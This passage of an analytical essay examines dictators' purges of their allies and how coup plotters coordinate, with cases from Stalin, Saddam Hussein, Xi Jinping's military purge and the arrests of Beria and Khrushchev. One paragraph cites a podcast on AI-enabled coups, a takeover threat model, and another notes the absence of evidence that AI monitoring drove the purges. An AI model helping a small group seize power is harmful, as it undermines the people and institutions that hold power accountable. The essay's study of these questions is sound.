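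In *The Rush To Personalize*, Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin argue that this sequence is common. In Svolik's account the ruler gains power gradually, while in theirs he may gain little for years and then a great deal at once. A failed coup shows him that his existing arrangements didn't deter people close to him, which gives him a reason to act. It also gives him the opportunity, because he learns which officers joined the plot, which stayed loyal and which waited to see who would win. Those who remain have seen a coup fail, and some will support tighter controls to avoid suspicion.

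Timoneda and colleagues studied dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010. They measured personalism each year by combining several indicators of a leader's control, including purges. To estimate the effect of a failed coup, they used a synthetic control method, which compares a country with a weighted average of similar countries that had no failed coup. If personalism followed the same path in both before the coup and diverged afterward, the coup is a plausible cause. They found large and fairly rapid rises in personalism after failed coups.

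Two other kinds of shock, failed assassination attempts and the outbreak of civil wars, did not produce the same rise. A ruler does not learn which of his generals are disloyal from an attack by a lone gunman, so this result helps to separate the paper's explanation from the simpler one that any threat to a ruler's life makes him seize more power.

Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell had concluded, more hopefully, that leaders who survive a coup may liberalise to remove the grievances behind it. When Chin repeated their analysis, he found that failed coups had no such effect. The two views are partly compatible, because Thyne and Powell were studying transitions to democracy, which are rare, and leaders could concentrate power in some countries and give it up in others. Coups don't fail at random, which remains a problem for Timoneda and colleagues. A ruler who was already getting stronger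 in ways that the measure misses would be more likely both to survive a coup and to take more power afterwards.

Failed coups are common enough to matter, and nearly three quarters of all coup attempts take place in dictatorships. Rebelling is therefore a dangerous way for allies to restrain a ruler, since a failed attempt may leave the other allies worse off than if nobody had tried.

### Why strong allies may stand aside

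Both explanations depend on the allies being weak, at least for a while. But rulers have also taken power from strong allies. Suharto in Indonesia slowly turned the army from an equal partner into an instrument of the presidency. Vladimir Putin began his rule among Yeltsin-era business magnates, security officials and ministers who had power of their own, and he gradually brought them under control.

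Some dictators may escape the threat partly because they have many allies. Everyone in the ruling coalition is safer if somebody stops the ruler from taking too much, but whoever does it bears the risk, so each ally would prefer that another act. Economists call this free riding, and it gets worse as the number of people who could act increases.

The volunteer's dilemma, a standard game, shows the effect. Suppose that any one ally could stop the ruler, that every ally gains 10 if someone does, and that whoever acts loses 2. In the equilibrium where all allies behave alike, each of two allies acts with probability 0.8, so the chance that neither acts is 4 per cent. With ten allies, each acts with probability 0.16 and the chance that nobody acts is about 17 per cent, so the ruler is safer than with two.

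Boix and Svolik's model contains no free riding of this kind, because an ally who stays loyal gets nothing if the ruler falls. That assumption suits a coup in which the winners take all the jobs, but it fits less well when ministers want to block an appointment or force the ruler to reverse a decree, since a minister who kept quiet also benefits if his colleagues succeed.

Records of coup attempts since 1946 are consistent with free riding. Where the ruling party is strong, soldiers make fewer attempts to replace the leader while keeping the regime, and where the army is strong, party officials make fewer. Party officials also make more attempts when the army relies heavily on armoured vehicles, perhaps because such vehicles are awkward to use in a coup and the officials can no longer leave the task to the generals. A one-standard-deviation increase in mechanisation is associated with a 12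 per cent rise in the likelihood of a party-led attempt. But distrust could produce much of the same pattern. A general may hold back because he fears the party will side with the ruler, rather than because he hopes it will act for him.

Allies who think ahead have a reason to protect one another. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016) describes a model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which any group can eliminate the rest if it has more power than they do. Suppose three ministers have 3, 4 and 5 units of power. The two weaker ones could eliminate the strongest, but the minister with 4 would then eliminate the minister with 3. The weakest foresees this and refuses to take part, so all three survive. If a fourth minister with 10 units joins them, the other three can safely combine to remove him, because they know that none of them will be eliminated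 afterwards. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that this is roughly what happened to Lavrentiy Beria, the Soviet security chief, after Stalin's death. The model assumes that a group with enough power can act together without difficulty, but free riding and distrust prevent this.

Timoneda (2020), in *Institutions as Signals*, argues that dictators in trouble enlarge their coalitions to reduce the plotters' share of power, then create visible institutions to advertise how much support they have. A new council could be a sign that the ruler is protecting himself from his allies, although in Boix and Svolik's account a council helps the allies watch the ruler.

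### Coup-proofing and what it costs

Coup-proofing means making coups harder, and most of its methods are much older than computers. A ruler can build a second armed force outside the army's chain of command. Gaddafi armed "revolutionary committees" in the 1980s and set up several overlapping paramilitary units, including a special brigade under one of his sons. Plotters have to defeat such forces or win them over, and every extra commander they approach might report them.

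Regular officers tend to resent a rival force that gets better pay and equipment. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana built up a separate presidential guard regiment, which was one of the grievances of the officers who overthrew him in 1966. Keeping forces apart so that they can't conspire also leaves them badly prepared to fight a war together.

The more serious difficulty is that a force able to protect the ruler can also remove him, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. A small guard does not threaten him but may fail to protect him, and every battalion he adds makes the guard's commander more powerful. Gehlbach and colleagues review models in which an army used for repression becomes able to demand concessions from the government, and even to overthrow it. A ruler who faces little unrest can rely on a small guard, while one who faces a rebellion may have to accept the risk of a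 larger one.

Appointing relatives doesn't reliably remove the threat. Hafez al-Assad of Syria gave his brother Rifaat command of the Defence Companies, a force that protected the regime in Damascus. When Hafez fell ill in late 1983, Rifaat tried to succeed him, and early the next year his troops confronted units loyal to Hafez in the capital. Hafez recovered and sent his brother abroad. He also removed senior officers loyal to Rifaat, a purge that Sudduth records.

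A ruler who rotates officers and governors every year or two gives them less time to build a personal following, and he can do it without accusing anyone of anything. Baturo and Olar (2026), who distinguish dismissals and reshuffles from purges, conclude that dictators' survival depends more on such routine management than accounts full of plots and executions suggest. But rotation also leaves commanders hardly knowing their troops and governors hardly knowing their provinces. Haile Selassie, the emperor of Ethiopia, rotated his officials for decades, but a committee made up largely of junior officers and ordinary soldiers deposed him in 1974.

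A ruler can also divide his secret police into several agencies and have them watch the army and one another. With informers in the barracks and ministries as well, a plotter can't be sure that the colonel he approaches won't report him. This surveillance protects the ruler even when no plot exists, because it stops people from finding out who agrees with them. But it also gives him bad information. Agencies that compete for his favour keep things from one another, and informers who are paid to report plots have a reason to invent them. Officers who are afraid to criticise the ruler may also stop telling him about military problems, such as tanks that don't work.

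All of these methods depend on the people the ruler appoints, and he must choose between loyalty and competence. Egorov and Sonin have studied why the most capable subordinate can be the most dangerous. One reason is that he is better at judging when betrayal would benefit him.

Suppose a security chief's post is worth 10 to him. A plotter offers him 16 to change sides, but the plotter will win only with strong army support, which three in ten plotters have. An incompetent chief can't tell strong plotters from weak ones, so betrayal is worth 0.3 × 16, or 4.8, to him, and he stays loyal. A competent chief can tell them apart, so he betrays the ruler only when the plot will succeed. He turns down weak plotters and accepts a strong plotter's offer, because a certain 16 is better than 10.

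The dictator could pay the competent chief more than 16, but a richer plotter could then offer 20. A ruler who fears coups may therefore prefer the less able candidate and accept worse government. This preference is strongest where losing office would mean prison or death.

### What happens under personalist rule?

A personalist ruler may stay in office for a very long time, as Gaddafi did for 42 years. Rulers who survive a coup attempt also tend to stay longer and repress more afterwards, and Timoneda and colleagues think the rulers' increased personal power explains part of this. But long tenure is a poor measure of how much personal power helps a ruler. Personal power takes years to accumulate, so a dictator whose allies remove him in his second year rarely appears in the data as a personalist. Comparing him with rulers who survived the dangerous period exaggerates the benefit, just as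 looking only at the survivors in the five-grab example makes their path seem safer than it was.

There is more research on the effects on war. The dissertation behind Sudduth's work on purges, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (2013, under her earlier name, Koga), reviews studies by Jessica Weeks and others, which found that personalist dictators start more international conflicts than either democracies or other dictatorships. Dictatorships with strong elites are about as selective as democracies in the wars they start. The usual explanation is that a leader whom insiders can remove for losing a war will choose his wars carefully. His threats are also more believable, because other governments know that he would be punished at home for backing down. Nobody can punish a personalist ruler, so his threats are less convincing and his adversaries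 may misjudge him.

One reason for caution about this explanation is Hein Goemans's argument that a dictator who expects his insiders to imprison or kill him may gamble on a war because they could remove him, whatever its outcome. Men who are ready to use violence may also be more likely to purge their colleagues and to attack neighbouring countries, in which case the lack of restraint from insiders would explain less than it seems to. The pattern in the conflict data is fairly well established, but its cause is less certain.

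Personal rule also tends to leave a ruler badly informed. Dictators usually end up in what Egorov and Sonin call an "informational vacuum", surrounded by loyal people who are not very good at their jobs. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin 2026) models this problem as self-reinforcing. Repression removes immediate threats, but it also makes losing power worse for the ruler. He therefore puts even more weight on loyalty when he appoints people, and his decisions get worse. Nobody has a good yearly measure of how much a dictator knows, so the evidence consists mainly of models and histories of particular disasters.

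The aftermath of personalist rule depends a good deal on how the ruler loses power. Work by Barbara Geddes and colleagues suggests that personalist regimes are more likely than other dictatorships to end in violence and less likely to give way to democracy. Gaddafi had dismantled the council and the party that might have replaced him peacefully, and it took a civil war to remove him in 2011. Armed groups were fighting over the country again within three years. In Togo, by contrast, Gnassingbé Eyadéma died of natural causes in 2005 after 38 years in power, and the army installed his son the same day.

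## What do purges show about when a ruler can strike?

A successful purge shows that the ruler was stronger than his victims, but not why. If the only sign of the allies' weakness is that they lost, the claim that rulers strike when their allies are weak is true by definition. We learn more from the purges by Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Xi Jinping if we look at what the allies could have done beforehand and what each ruler knew about them. No one has produced good public evidence in any of the three cases that the victims were about to remove the ruler.

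### Stalin, 1936 to 1938

By 1936 Stalin had been the party's general secretary for 14 years, and many officials owed him their careers, but his colleagues still ran large parts of the state. Oleg Khlevniuk's *Master of the House* (2009), which draws on the Politburo's archives, found that in the early 1930s these colleagues argued with Stalin over budgets and protected their own officials, though none could challenge him as leader any longer. Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and the other senior commanders led more than a million soldiers, so in principle Stalin's allies had the means to overthrow him.

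The army's commanders did not control the political police, the NKVD, which had its own officers inside army units. In September 1936 Stalin replaced the NKVD's chief, Genrikh Yagoda, with Nikolai Yezhov, a party official from outside the police. The NKVD arrested Tukhachevsky in May 1937. A closed court tried him and seven other commanders in a single day in June, and executioners shot them within hours. The police later arrested five of the eight senior officers who had sat among the judges, and none of the five survived. In 1956 Khrushchev told a party congress that 98 of the 139 people elected to the Central Committee in 1934 had been arrested and shot.

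Stalin received plenty of information about plots, but nearly all of it was false. In 1930 two arrested military instructors named Tukhachevsky as the leader of a planned coup. Stalin checked the claim with other commanders and then wrote to his colleague Vyacheslav Molotov that Tukhachevsky was "100% clean". In 1937 the police beat similar confessions out of prisoners, and these were enough to have him killed. A Soviet court annulled the verdict 20 years later.

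Historians disagree about whether Stalin believed the confessions. In *The Red Army and the Great Terror* (2015), Peter Whitewood argues that he did, because the police had been warning him for years about foreign agents in the army and he expected a war. Others think he was coldly removing anyone who might one day replace him. If Whitewood is right, surveillance made Stalin feel less secure, since his police kept finding the enemies he suspected. He did not need accurate information to win under either interpretation.

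Stalin needed to keep his victims apart. Before Tukhachevsky's arrest, Stalin moved him from Moscow to a minor command on the Volga, away from officers who might have helped him. Central Committee members voted on Tukhachevsky's expulsion separately, on forms sent to each of them, so anyone who considered refusing had to assume the others had already signed. The police also isolated senior officials by first arresting people around them. Sergo Ordzhonikidze, who ran heavy industry, quarrelled with Stalin over the arrests of his managers. The police arrested one of his brothers and his chief deputy before he died in February 1937, almost certainly by suicide.

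### Saddam Hussein, July 1979

Saddam had built up the security services during his decade as deputy to Iraq's president, Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr. One of Saddam's cousins was defence minister and a half-brother held a senior post in intelligence. His rivals in the Revolutionary Command Council, the regime's highest body, ran ministries and party offices but had few armed men of their own, so they were much weaker than Stalin's marshals.

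Al-Bakr resigned on 16 July, officially because of his health. The council's secretary, Muhyi Abdul-Hussein, had objected to the handover in front of his colleagues and asked for a vote, so Saddam needed no informer to identify him as an opponent. Security officers arrested Abdul-Hussein and got him to confess to a conspiracy with Syria.

On 22 July Saddam gathered several hundred senior party members in a hall in Baghdad and had the meeting filmed. Abdul-Hussein recited his confession, and then an official read out the names of supposed accomplices. Guards led away more than 60 people, one after another, and those still seated began to shout their loyalty to Saddam. A special court sentenced 22 men to death, including five members of the council, and Saddam made other party leaders join the firing squads. Kanan Makiya (1989), in *Republic of Fear*, emphasises that this made the survivors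 accomplices in the executions, who would have had much to answer for if Saddam fell.

According to Myerson's theory, a gathering like this should have protected Saddam's supporters, because they all saw what he was doing to their colleagues. But they had no means of acting on what they saw. The guards at the doors worked for Saddam, and anyone whose name had not yet been called could hope that it wouldn't be.

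Some of the victims probably wanted al-Bakr to stay as president, or favoured the union that Iraq and Syria were then negotiating, which might have left Saddam ranking below both countries' presidents. That doesn't mean they were planning a coup, and most historians think the regime invented or greatly exaggerated the plot. The timing seems at odds with Sudduth's finding that rulers who take over without a coup purge least at the start, but Saddam had already controlled the security services for years when he became president.

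### What happened to China's collective leadership?

Svolik's 2012 book used China as an example of power-sharing institutions that worked. After Mao Zedong's death, Deng Xiaoping and other party elders tried to stop one man from dominating the party again. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. By the 2000s, unwritten rules covered the more important party posts. The top leader was expected to leave after about ten years, and his senior colleagues were expected to retire at around 68. Hu Jintao handed the party leadership to Xi Jinping on schedule in November 2012.

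In March 2018 China's legislature abolished the presidential term limit by 2,958 votes to 2. The presidency carries little power of its own, so the vote mattered mainly as a signal that Xi intended to stay. He took a third term as party leader in 2022, aged 69. The next party congress will meet in the second half of 2027, and Xi is widely expected to seek a fourth term there (Loo 2026, *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*).

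The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, has lost most of its members since 2022, though its rules have not changed. In 2022 it consisted of Xi and six generals. Li Shangfu, the defence minister, was removed in 2023, and Miao Hua, who ran political work in the army, and He Weidong, a vice-chairman, were removed in 2025. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into the senior vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and the chief of the joint staff, Liu Zhenli. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported that this left two of the seven members active, including Xi. The other is Zhang Shengmin, whose career has been in discipline and personnel work. Zhang Youxia and Liu formally remained on the state commission, a parallel body with the same members, until 28 August.

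The party followed its procedures throughout. The Politburo approved the expulsion of Zhang Youxia and Liu on 21 September, and the Central Committee, which alone can choose the party commission's members, confirmed it at a plenum that ended on 29 October. Caixin's *五中全会人事调整一览 张升民上将增选为中央政治局委员* (2026) reported 33 expulsions from the party at that meeting: 24 full members of the committee and nine alternates, who can fill vacant seats. According to People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), 162 full members and 117 alternates attended, compared with the 205 and 171 elected in 2022. Since then, 37 full members and 15 alternates have lost their places, and nearly 20 more full members were absent, although only three were formally under investigation (IANS's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026)).

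China's experience fits Boix and Svolik's claim that institutions restrain a ruler only while his allies can threaten him. It also shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether the allies still can, since Svolik himself judged these institutions a success. A timetable may last for years because the ruler's colleagues are strong enough to enforce it, or because nobody has yet tried to break it.

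Some evidence that Xi's allies had become weaker does not depend on the outcome of the purge. In *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* (2026), an essay collection from the Washington research institute CSIS, John Culver compares the current purge with the one that followed the massacre of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Two half-brothers on the commission, Yang Shangkun and Yang Baibing, tried to push out generals who had opposed using the army against the protesters. Between 1989 and 1992, six of the seven regional commanders lost their posts and the commission shrank from ten members to four. But Deng and other elders had their own standing in the army, and in 1992 they removed both Yangs. No comparable group has emerged to stop Xi.

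Xi's earlier behaviour supports the same conclusion. *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?* (Wuthnow, 2026) compares the officers who fell between 2012 and 2015 with those who fell from 2023 onwards. The first group mostly held ranks equivalent to a US two-star general and worked in less important regional posts. The second included at least 18 officers at roughly four-star level, many of them in Beijing. Wuthnow suggests that Xi may at first have lacked the political capital to remove more senior men, or needed their support for his reorganisation of the army. This resembles the gradual accumulation of power in Svolik's model, but without the secrecy. Every member of the Central Committee knew about the end of term limits in 2018, and this did not stop Xi.

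### How many commanders have fallen?

Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, found that China had officially purged 36 generals and lieutenant generals since 2022. Another 65 were missing or possibly purged, for a total of 101. These include 41 of the 47 officers who held the top rank in 2022 or reached it later. Xi himself promoted 35 generals and admirals to that rank from 2020 onwards, and 29 of them are among the 101.

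About two thirds of the 101 cases are unconfirmed, and the researchers inferred most of these from an officer's absence at meetings he should have attended. But absence doesn't always mean that an officer has been purged. Wang Qiang, who commanded the central theatre, one of five regional commands, went missing, reappeared and only later lost his post. The true number by early 2026 was therefore probably between 36 and 101. But the dataset, which CSIS (2026) updated to 20 February, leaves out officers below lieutenant general and anything that has happened since.

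The later removals have reached further into Xi's own circle. The October list in Sing Tao Daily's *中共五中全會閉幕 張升民增選為政治局委員 34名中委及候補中委被撤銷* (2026) has 34 names. Of these, 33 were expelled from the party, and one alternate lost his party posts but kept his membership. Sixteen of the 34 come from the armed forces, including Zhong Shaojun, who had been Xi's personal aide since Xi ran Zhejiang province in the 2000s.

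### Corruption, faction or fear of a rival?

According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), investigators found that Zhang and Liu had formed cliques, been disloyal and dishonest to the party, and taken huge bribes in return for promotions. In January the army's newspaper had also accused them of undermining Xi's authority as the commission's chairman. The cases have gone to military prosecutors.

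Thomas Christensen, writing in the CSIS collection, calls the corruption charge against Zhang Youxia a "red herring", because anyone near the top of the Chinese army has paid bribes, taken them or put up with them. If he is right, corruption explains how Xi can remove almost any general, but not why he picked this one. (Christensen also considers an allegation that Zhang Youxia spied for the United States probably false, and it does not appear among the charges that Xinhua listed in September.)

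Corruption probably explains more about the start of the purge, which began in 2023 with the Rocket Force. This force controls China's nuclear missiles and had a corrupt purchasing system. All four of its past commanders have now been purged. A ruler preparing for a possible war would have reason to act against officers who bought faulty equipment, even if he felt safe from them.

Other analysts see a struggle between a faction with roots in Fujian province, led by He Weidong and Miao Hua, and an older guard led by Zhang Youxia. Wuthnow tested this idea on the careers of 43 officers whom the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military lists as purged between 2023 and 2025. Eighteen had a career connection with He, but only four, including He and Miao, had served in the army group where the faction supposedly began. Most of the 43 had no link to either man. Officers who served in the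 same region needn't have been friends, and a faction could exist without leaving a trace in career records, so this evidence weakens the factional account but can't rule it out.

Fear of a rival explains Zhang Youxia's removal better than it explains most of the others. His father was a close friend of Xi's father, he had fought in the 1979 war with Vietnam, and after He's removal he and Liu were the only commission members with experience commanding operations. Wuthnow accepts that Xi may have seen him as a threat, but doubts that this explains the earlier removals, because few of those officers had notable ties to Zhang Youxia. However, a ruler who wanted to keep all his generals insecure would not need his victims to be connected. The political scientist Guoguang Wu argues that Xi follows a "Stalin logic" of continual upheaval, which would account for the wide scatter of victims.

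Wuthnow thinks Xi mainly wanted to get the army ready for its 2027 modernisation target. Before a conference in June 2024, 13 of the 15 officers on the list came from the Rocket Force or from weapons purchasing. Afterwards, 21 of 25 came from other parts of the military, and 16 of the 25 were operational commanders. He thinks inspectors who began with missiles found problems elsewhere and kept investigating. He adds that Xi, unlike Stalin, left most senior officers in place. This claim is harder to defend if many of the missing officers in Lin and colleagues' data were in fact purged, since the 101 cases affect about 52 per cent of the army's 176 most senior posts.

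These motives are compatible, and the public record does not clearly distinguish them. If Wuthnow is right, the purge reveals little about how much Xi feared a coup, but it would still show that generals commanding hundreds of thousands of soldiers could not protect themselves from him.

### What did Xi know, and who did the work?

No public evidence shows that Zhang Youxia, Liu or any of the others planned to remove Xi. The Central Military Commission's disciplinary body investigated Zhang and Liu, and Wuthnow thinks its inspectors may have worked upwards from lower-level aides over several years. Where most senior officers have something to hide, investigators need only witnesses to ordinary wrongdoing, not evidence of a plot, and every arrested subordinate could testify against his superior.

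No public evidence links AI monitoring to these removals either. Xinhua credits the military's disciplinary investigators, and neither Wuthnow nor the CSIS analysts include AI monitoring in their explanations. China has software for measuring party members' loyalty, but the purge's success is not evidence that Xi used anything like it on his generals. Stalin and Saddam also destroyed much of their elites, using informers, police files and forced confessions.

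It is less clear why the generals did not resist together, because outsiders don't know what they said to one another. The army's structure must have made joint resistance difficult. A political commissar of similar rank works beside each senior commander to keep the unit loyal to the party, so a commander who wanted to move troops would have had to win over his commissar or get round him. Daniel Mattingly analysed 12,000 promotions and found that ties to the commission's vice-chairmen came to matter much less for an officer's career under Xi, so fewer officers owed them anything.

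Xi also removed his generals over two and a half years rather than all at once. Each vacancy gave somebody an acting command, and each survivor could hope that the investigators had finished. If Zhang Youxia and He were rivals, Zhang may have welcomed He's fall in 2025, although it left him more vulnerable.

The investigators have benefited from the purge. Zhang Shengmin, who led the discipline inspectors, became a vice-chairman in late 2025 and joined the Politburo in October 2026 (ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026)). Wuthnow mentions a parallel with Kliment Voroshilov, the political officer who helped carry out Stalin's purge of the army and kept his place as a marshal. But Stalin's police chiefs Yagoda and Yezhov were both eventually shot.

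In July 2026 Xi replaced the head of the army's anti-corruption work with Zhang Shuguang, according to The Straits Times' *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China's army* (2026). Wuthnow describes the inspectorate as the only part of the army's supervisory system that the purge has not touched, though Lin and colleagues count two of its leaders among those who have fallen or disappeared. The military courts and the appointments department, which were supposed to give Xi other sources of information, have lost senior people, so he now depends more on the inspectorate to tell him which officers are honest.

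### What do purges cost an army?

Stalin's purge drove about 35,000 officers out of the Red Army in 1937 and 1938, and roughly a third of them had returned by 1940. In the winter of 1939 the Soviet Union attacked Finland, which had a far smaller army, and lost more than 120,000 soldiers in about three and a half months. The weakness of the Soviet command also encouraged Hitler to invade in 1941. Historians disagree about how much the purge was to blame for these events. The Red Army roughly tripled in size between 1937 and 1941 and would have been short of experienced officers even without the purge.

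Saddam's victims in 1979 were mostly politicians, so the army lost few of its commanders. If the purge hurt Iraq militarily, it did so through his decisions. Fourteen months later he invaded Iran, expecting a short war, but it lasted eight years. Nobody can know whether the men he had executed would have dissuaded him. In *The Dictator's Army*, Caitlin Talmadge (2015) argues that Iraqi units fought much better late in the war, after Saddam relaxed some of his protections against coups and gave competent officers more freedom. This suggests that his earlier fear of his own army had made it less effective.

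China has not fought a war since its purge began, so the evidence comes from vacancies and exercises. In early 2026 only 11 of 52 key posts had a confirmed holder. Acting officers filled another 23, 12 appeared to be vacant, and the status of the rest was unknown. In August many senior posts still seemed to have acting or unconfirmed holders, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) quotes one security scholar who does not expect Xi to fill the Central Military Commission before the party congress in late 2027. Officers normally spend three to five years in one grade before moving to the next, and the purge has also removed many of those next in line.

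The purges seem to have disrupted large exercises more than routine work. In 2024 the army began major exercises around Taiwan within three or four days of the events that provoked them. It took 19 days in April 2025 and 12 that December. The April drill looked improvised, and the command facing Taiwan had no commander for nine months that year. Joint exercises with Russia fell from 14 to six. Political calculations could also explain some of these changes. But day-to-day military activity around Taiwan reached record levels in 2025, and the number of exercises near the Indian border stayed about the same.

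Wuthnow expects the army to recover and perhaps improve, because the officers who move up will be better educated and more familiar with modern technology. He also worries that these officers will be less able to argue with Xi if he becomes too confident about a war. Christensen similarly worries that if Xi removed some of his generals for telling him the army would not be ready by 2027, their replacements have a strong incentive to tell him it will be ready.

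## How have plotters coordinated while being watched?

None of the men whom Stalin, Saddam and Xi purged managed to act together against their ruler. Insiders elsewhere have done so, sometimes while believing the secret police were listening. They had to find allies without approaching anyone who would report them, and then convince the rest of the regime that they had already won.

### Backing the likely winner

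*Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, explains how plotters persuade other officers to join them. Singh collected data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and spent 300 hours interviewing participants. He looked most closely at the Soviet coup of August 1991 and at seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. He concludes that a coup is a coordination game, a situation in which everyone wants to do what he expects the others to do, so officers join whichever side they think will win.

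Both sides in a coup want to rule the country rather than wreck it, so soldiers are reluctant to fire on one another, and the losers usually surrender or flee. Singh therefore rejects the older view that a coup is a small battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins. Singh also rejects another older view, that a coup is a kind of election in which officers support the side they agree with. Most of the Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed said that their political opinions had little to do with their choice.

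A hypothetical example shows why an officer's opinion of the president might matter little. A colonel hears that a coup has begun. If he joins, he gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 30 if it fails. If he stays loyal, he gains 5 if it fails and loses 5 if it succeeds. Joining is better for him only if he thinks the coup has more than a 70 per cent chance of success. Even if he detests the president, that threshold stays the same, because one regiment rarely decides the outcome and he will live under the winner whatever he does.

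In Boix and Svolik's model, each ally acts on his own private impression of the regime's strength. Plotters try to replace these private impressions with a public one, which is why they so often seize the radio or television station first. A colonel who hears a broadcast learns what the plotters want him to believe, as he would from a private message, but he also knows that every other colonel has heard it. According to Singh, the announcement should therefore say little about the government's crimes and declare that the coup has succeeded and the rest of the army supports it. This becomes more believable if nobody contradicts it for an hour or two.

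Plotters can do the same thing in a meeting. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson describes a tactic from Singh's book in which the plotters call the senior commanders together, announce that everyone present has agreed to a coup, and wait to see if anyone objects. Davidson, who studies how AI could help a small group seize power, thinks a tenth of an army could win this way. The rest might prefer the president, but none of them can safely ask his colleagues whether they agree.

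A coup can also fail by the same logic. In August 1991 the Soviet plotters commanded far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters did. Yeltsin's side spread the message that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting them. The plotters became so unsure of their own troops that they called off the attack on the parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed.

Singh found that coups led by higher-ranking officers are more likely to succeed. Generals can summon other commanders and send orders down the chain of command, and some soldiers who carry out those orders don't know they are taking part in a coup. Majors and lieutenant colonels command troops directly and can move them quickly, but they have less influence over what the rest of the army believes. Coups led by soldiers below those ranks more often lead to bloodshed.

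Rank may explain less of the difference in coup success than it seems to. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters act as soon as the prize justifies the risk of execution. If so, the success rate reflects the odds they waited for. A general with a comfortable post would presumably wait for better odds than a lieutenant with little to lose, so generals could succeed more often even if rank gave them no advantage during the coup itself.

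Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, accepts most of Singh's theory but thinks he dismisses ideology too quickly. The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 told their colleagues that the whole army had joined them. This stopped being believable once it was clear that Hitler had survived their bomb, because everyone assumed that ordinary soldiers would not act against him while he lived. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers were starting to think that a revolt by junior officers might succeed, but after the emperor ordered the army to put it down, no one of importance could support it. In both cases, what soldiers believed in affected what officers expected one another to do. This is compatible with a coordination game, but it limits which claims plotters can make believable.

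Orbach also objects that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana and that his data begin in 1950. The start date matters less than the choice of cases, since coups were common in many places after 1950. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, four fifths of sub-Saharan African countries, two thirds of Latin American countries and half of Asian countries had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000.

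### Beria, June 1953

After Stalin's death in March 1953, Georgy Malenkov became premier of the Soviet Union. Lavrentiy Beria became one of his deputies and head of the MVD, the interior ministry, which now included the political police. Because Beria was not the country's leader, his arrest by his colleagues was not strictly a coup, but it is a good test of whether people can plot against the man who runs the surveillance.

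Joseph Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion* (2022), a history of Soviet and Chinese power struggles, argues that this surveillance was a major reason for the plot. Beria was friendly to his colleagues and rarely disagreed with them about policy. But he controlled the archives of Stalin's repressions, in which they had all taken part, and they thought he was listening to them. Malenkov and Khrushchev therefore avoided talking at Malenkov's home, although they later learned that nobody had been eavesdropping there. After Beria's arrest, the defence minister, Nikolai Bulganin, reported that recordings of five of the leaders, including himself, had been found. Under interrogation, Beria denied ordering any.

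Khrushchev approached the other members of the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, one at a time and in person. Kliment Voroshilov began their conversation by loudly praising Beria, so Khrushchev didn't mention the plan to him. According to Khrushchev, Lazar Kaganovich first asked who else was involved and agreed only when he heard that they had a majority, but Kaganovich denied this. Anastas Mikoyan said he had agreed only to move Beria to the oil industry.

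The plotters also needed armed men from outside the police. Khrushchev explains in his memoirs, excerpted in Time's *Khrushchev*, that the Presidium's bodyguards obeyed Beria and could have arrested all the plotters. Khrushchev recruited General Kirill Moskalenko, the air-defence commander, and ten other generals and marshals joined, including Georgy Zhukov. Another marshal had already refused but evidently did not tell Beria.

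On 26 June the officers waited in a room next to the Presidium's meeting until Malenkov pressed a hidden button. When they came in, several members jumped to their feet, and Zhukov thought some of them suspected a military coup. Moskalenko believed that only four members had known about the arrest beforehand: Khrushchev, Malenkov, Molotov and Bulganin. With the eleven officers, that makes 15 people, or perhaps 20 counting those who knew part of the plan.

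No reliable evidence shows that anyone warned Beria. Malenkov's former assistant later claimed that Khrushchev and Bulganin had left a note with the word "alarm" in Beria's office, but he also described Malenkov as the plot's organiser and Khrushchev as a suspect, which contradicts most other accounts. Beria's letters from prison suggest that he was astonished.

The plotters denied the political police, the MVD, the chance to choose a side. They sent the commander of the Moscow military district, a supporter of Beria, to an exercise in Kalinin. Moskalenko took his place and brought two tank divisions into the capital. The officers hid Beria in the Kremlin until about midnight, replaced the guards around the building with thirty of their own men, and drove him to an army garrison. Troops surrounded the MVD's buildings, so its officers would have had to fight the army to free Beria.

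### Khrushchev, October 1964

Eleven years later, Khrushchev's colleagues removed him with the help of the political police, by then called the KGB. They prepared for months and told many more people. Leonid Mlechin's popular history *Октябрьский (1964 г.) Пленум и судьба страны* (2014) describes many private negotiations before the Presidium met without Khrushchev on 12 October. The plotters had also won over regional party officials. No exact number is available, but dozens of people must have known at least that something was being prepared.

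Most of these conversations were easy to deny. In *My Father Nikita Khrushchev's Downfall*, Sergei Khrushchev recalls learning that Leonid Brezhnev complained to colleagues about his father's rudeness and suggested a Central Committee meeting to "criticize" the leader's style of work, without mentioning removal. He attributes this omission to Brezhnev's fear of taking the final step. It was also a safe way to recruit people, because a colleague who stayed loyal to Khrushchev could have reported only a complaint.

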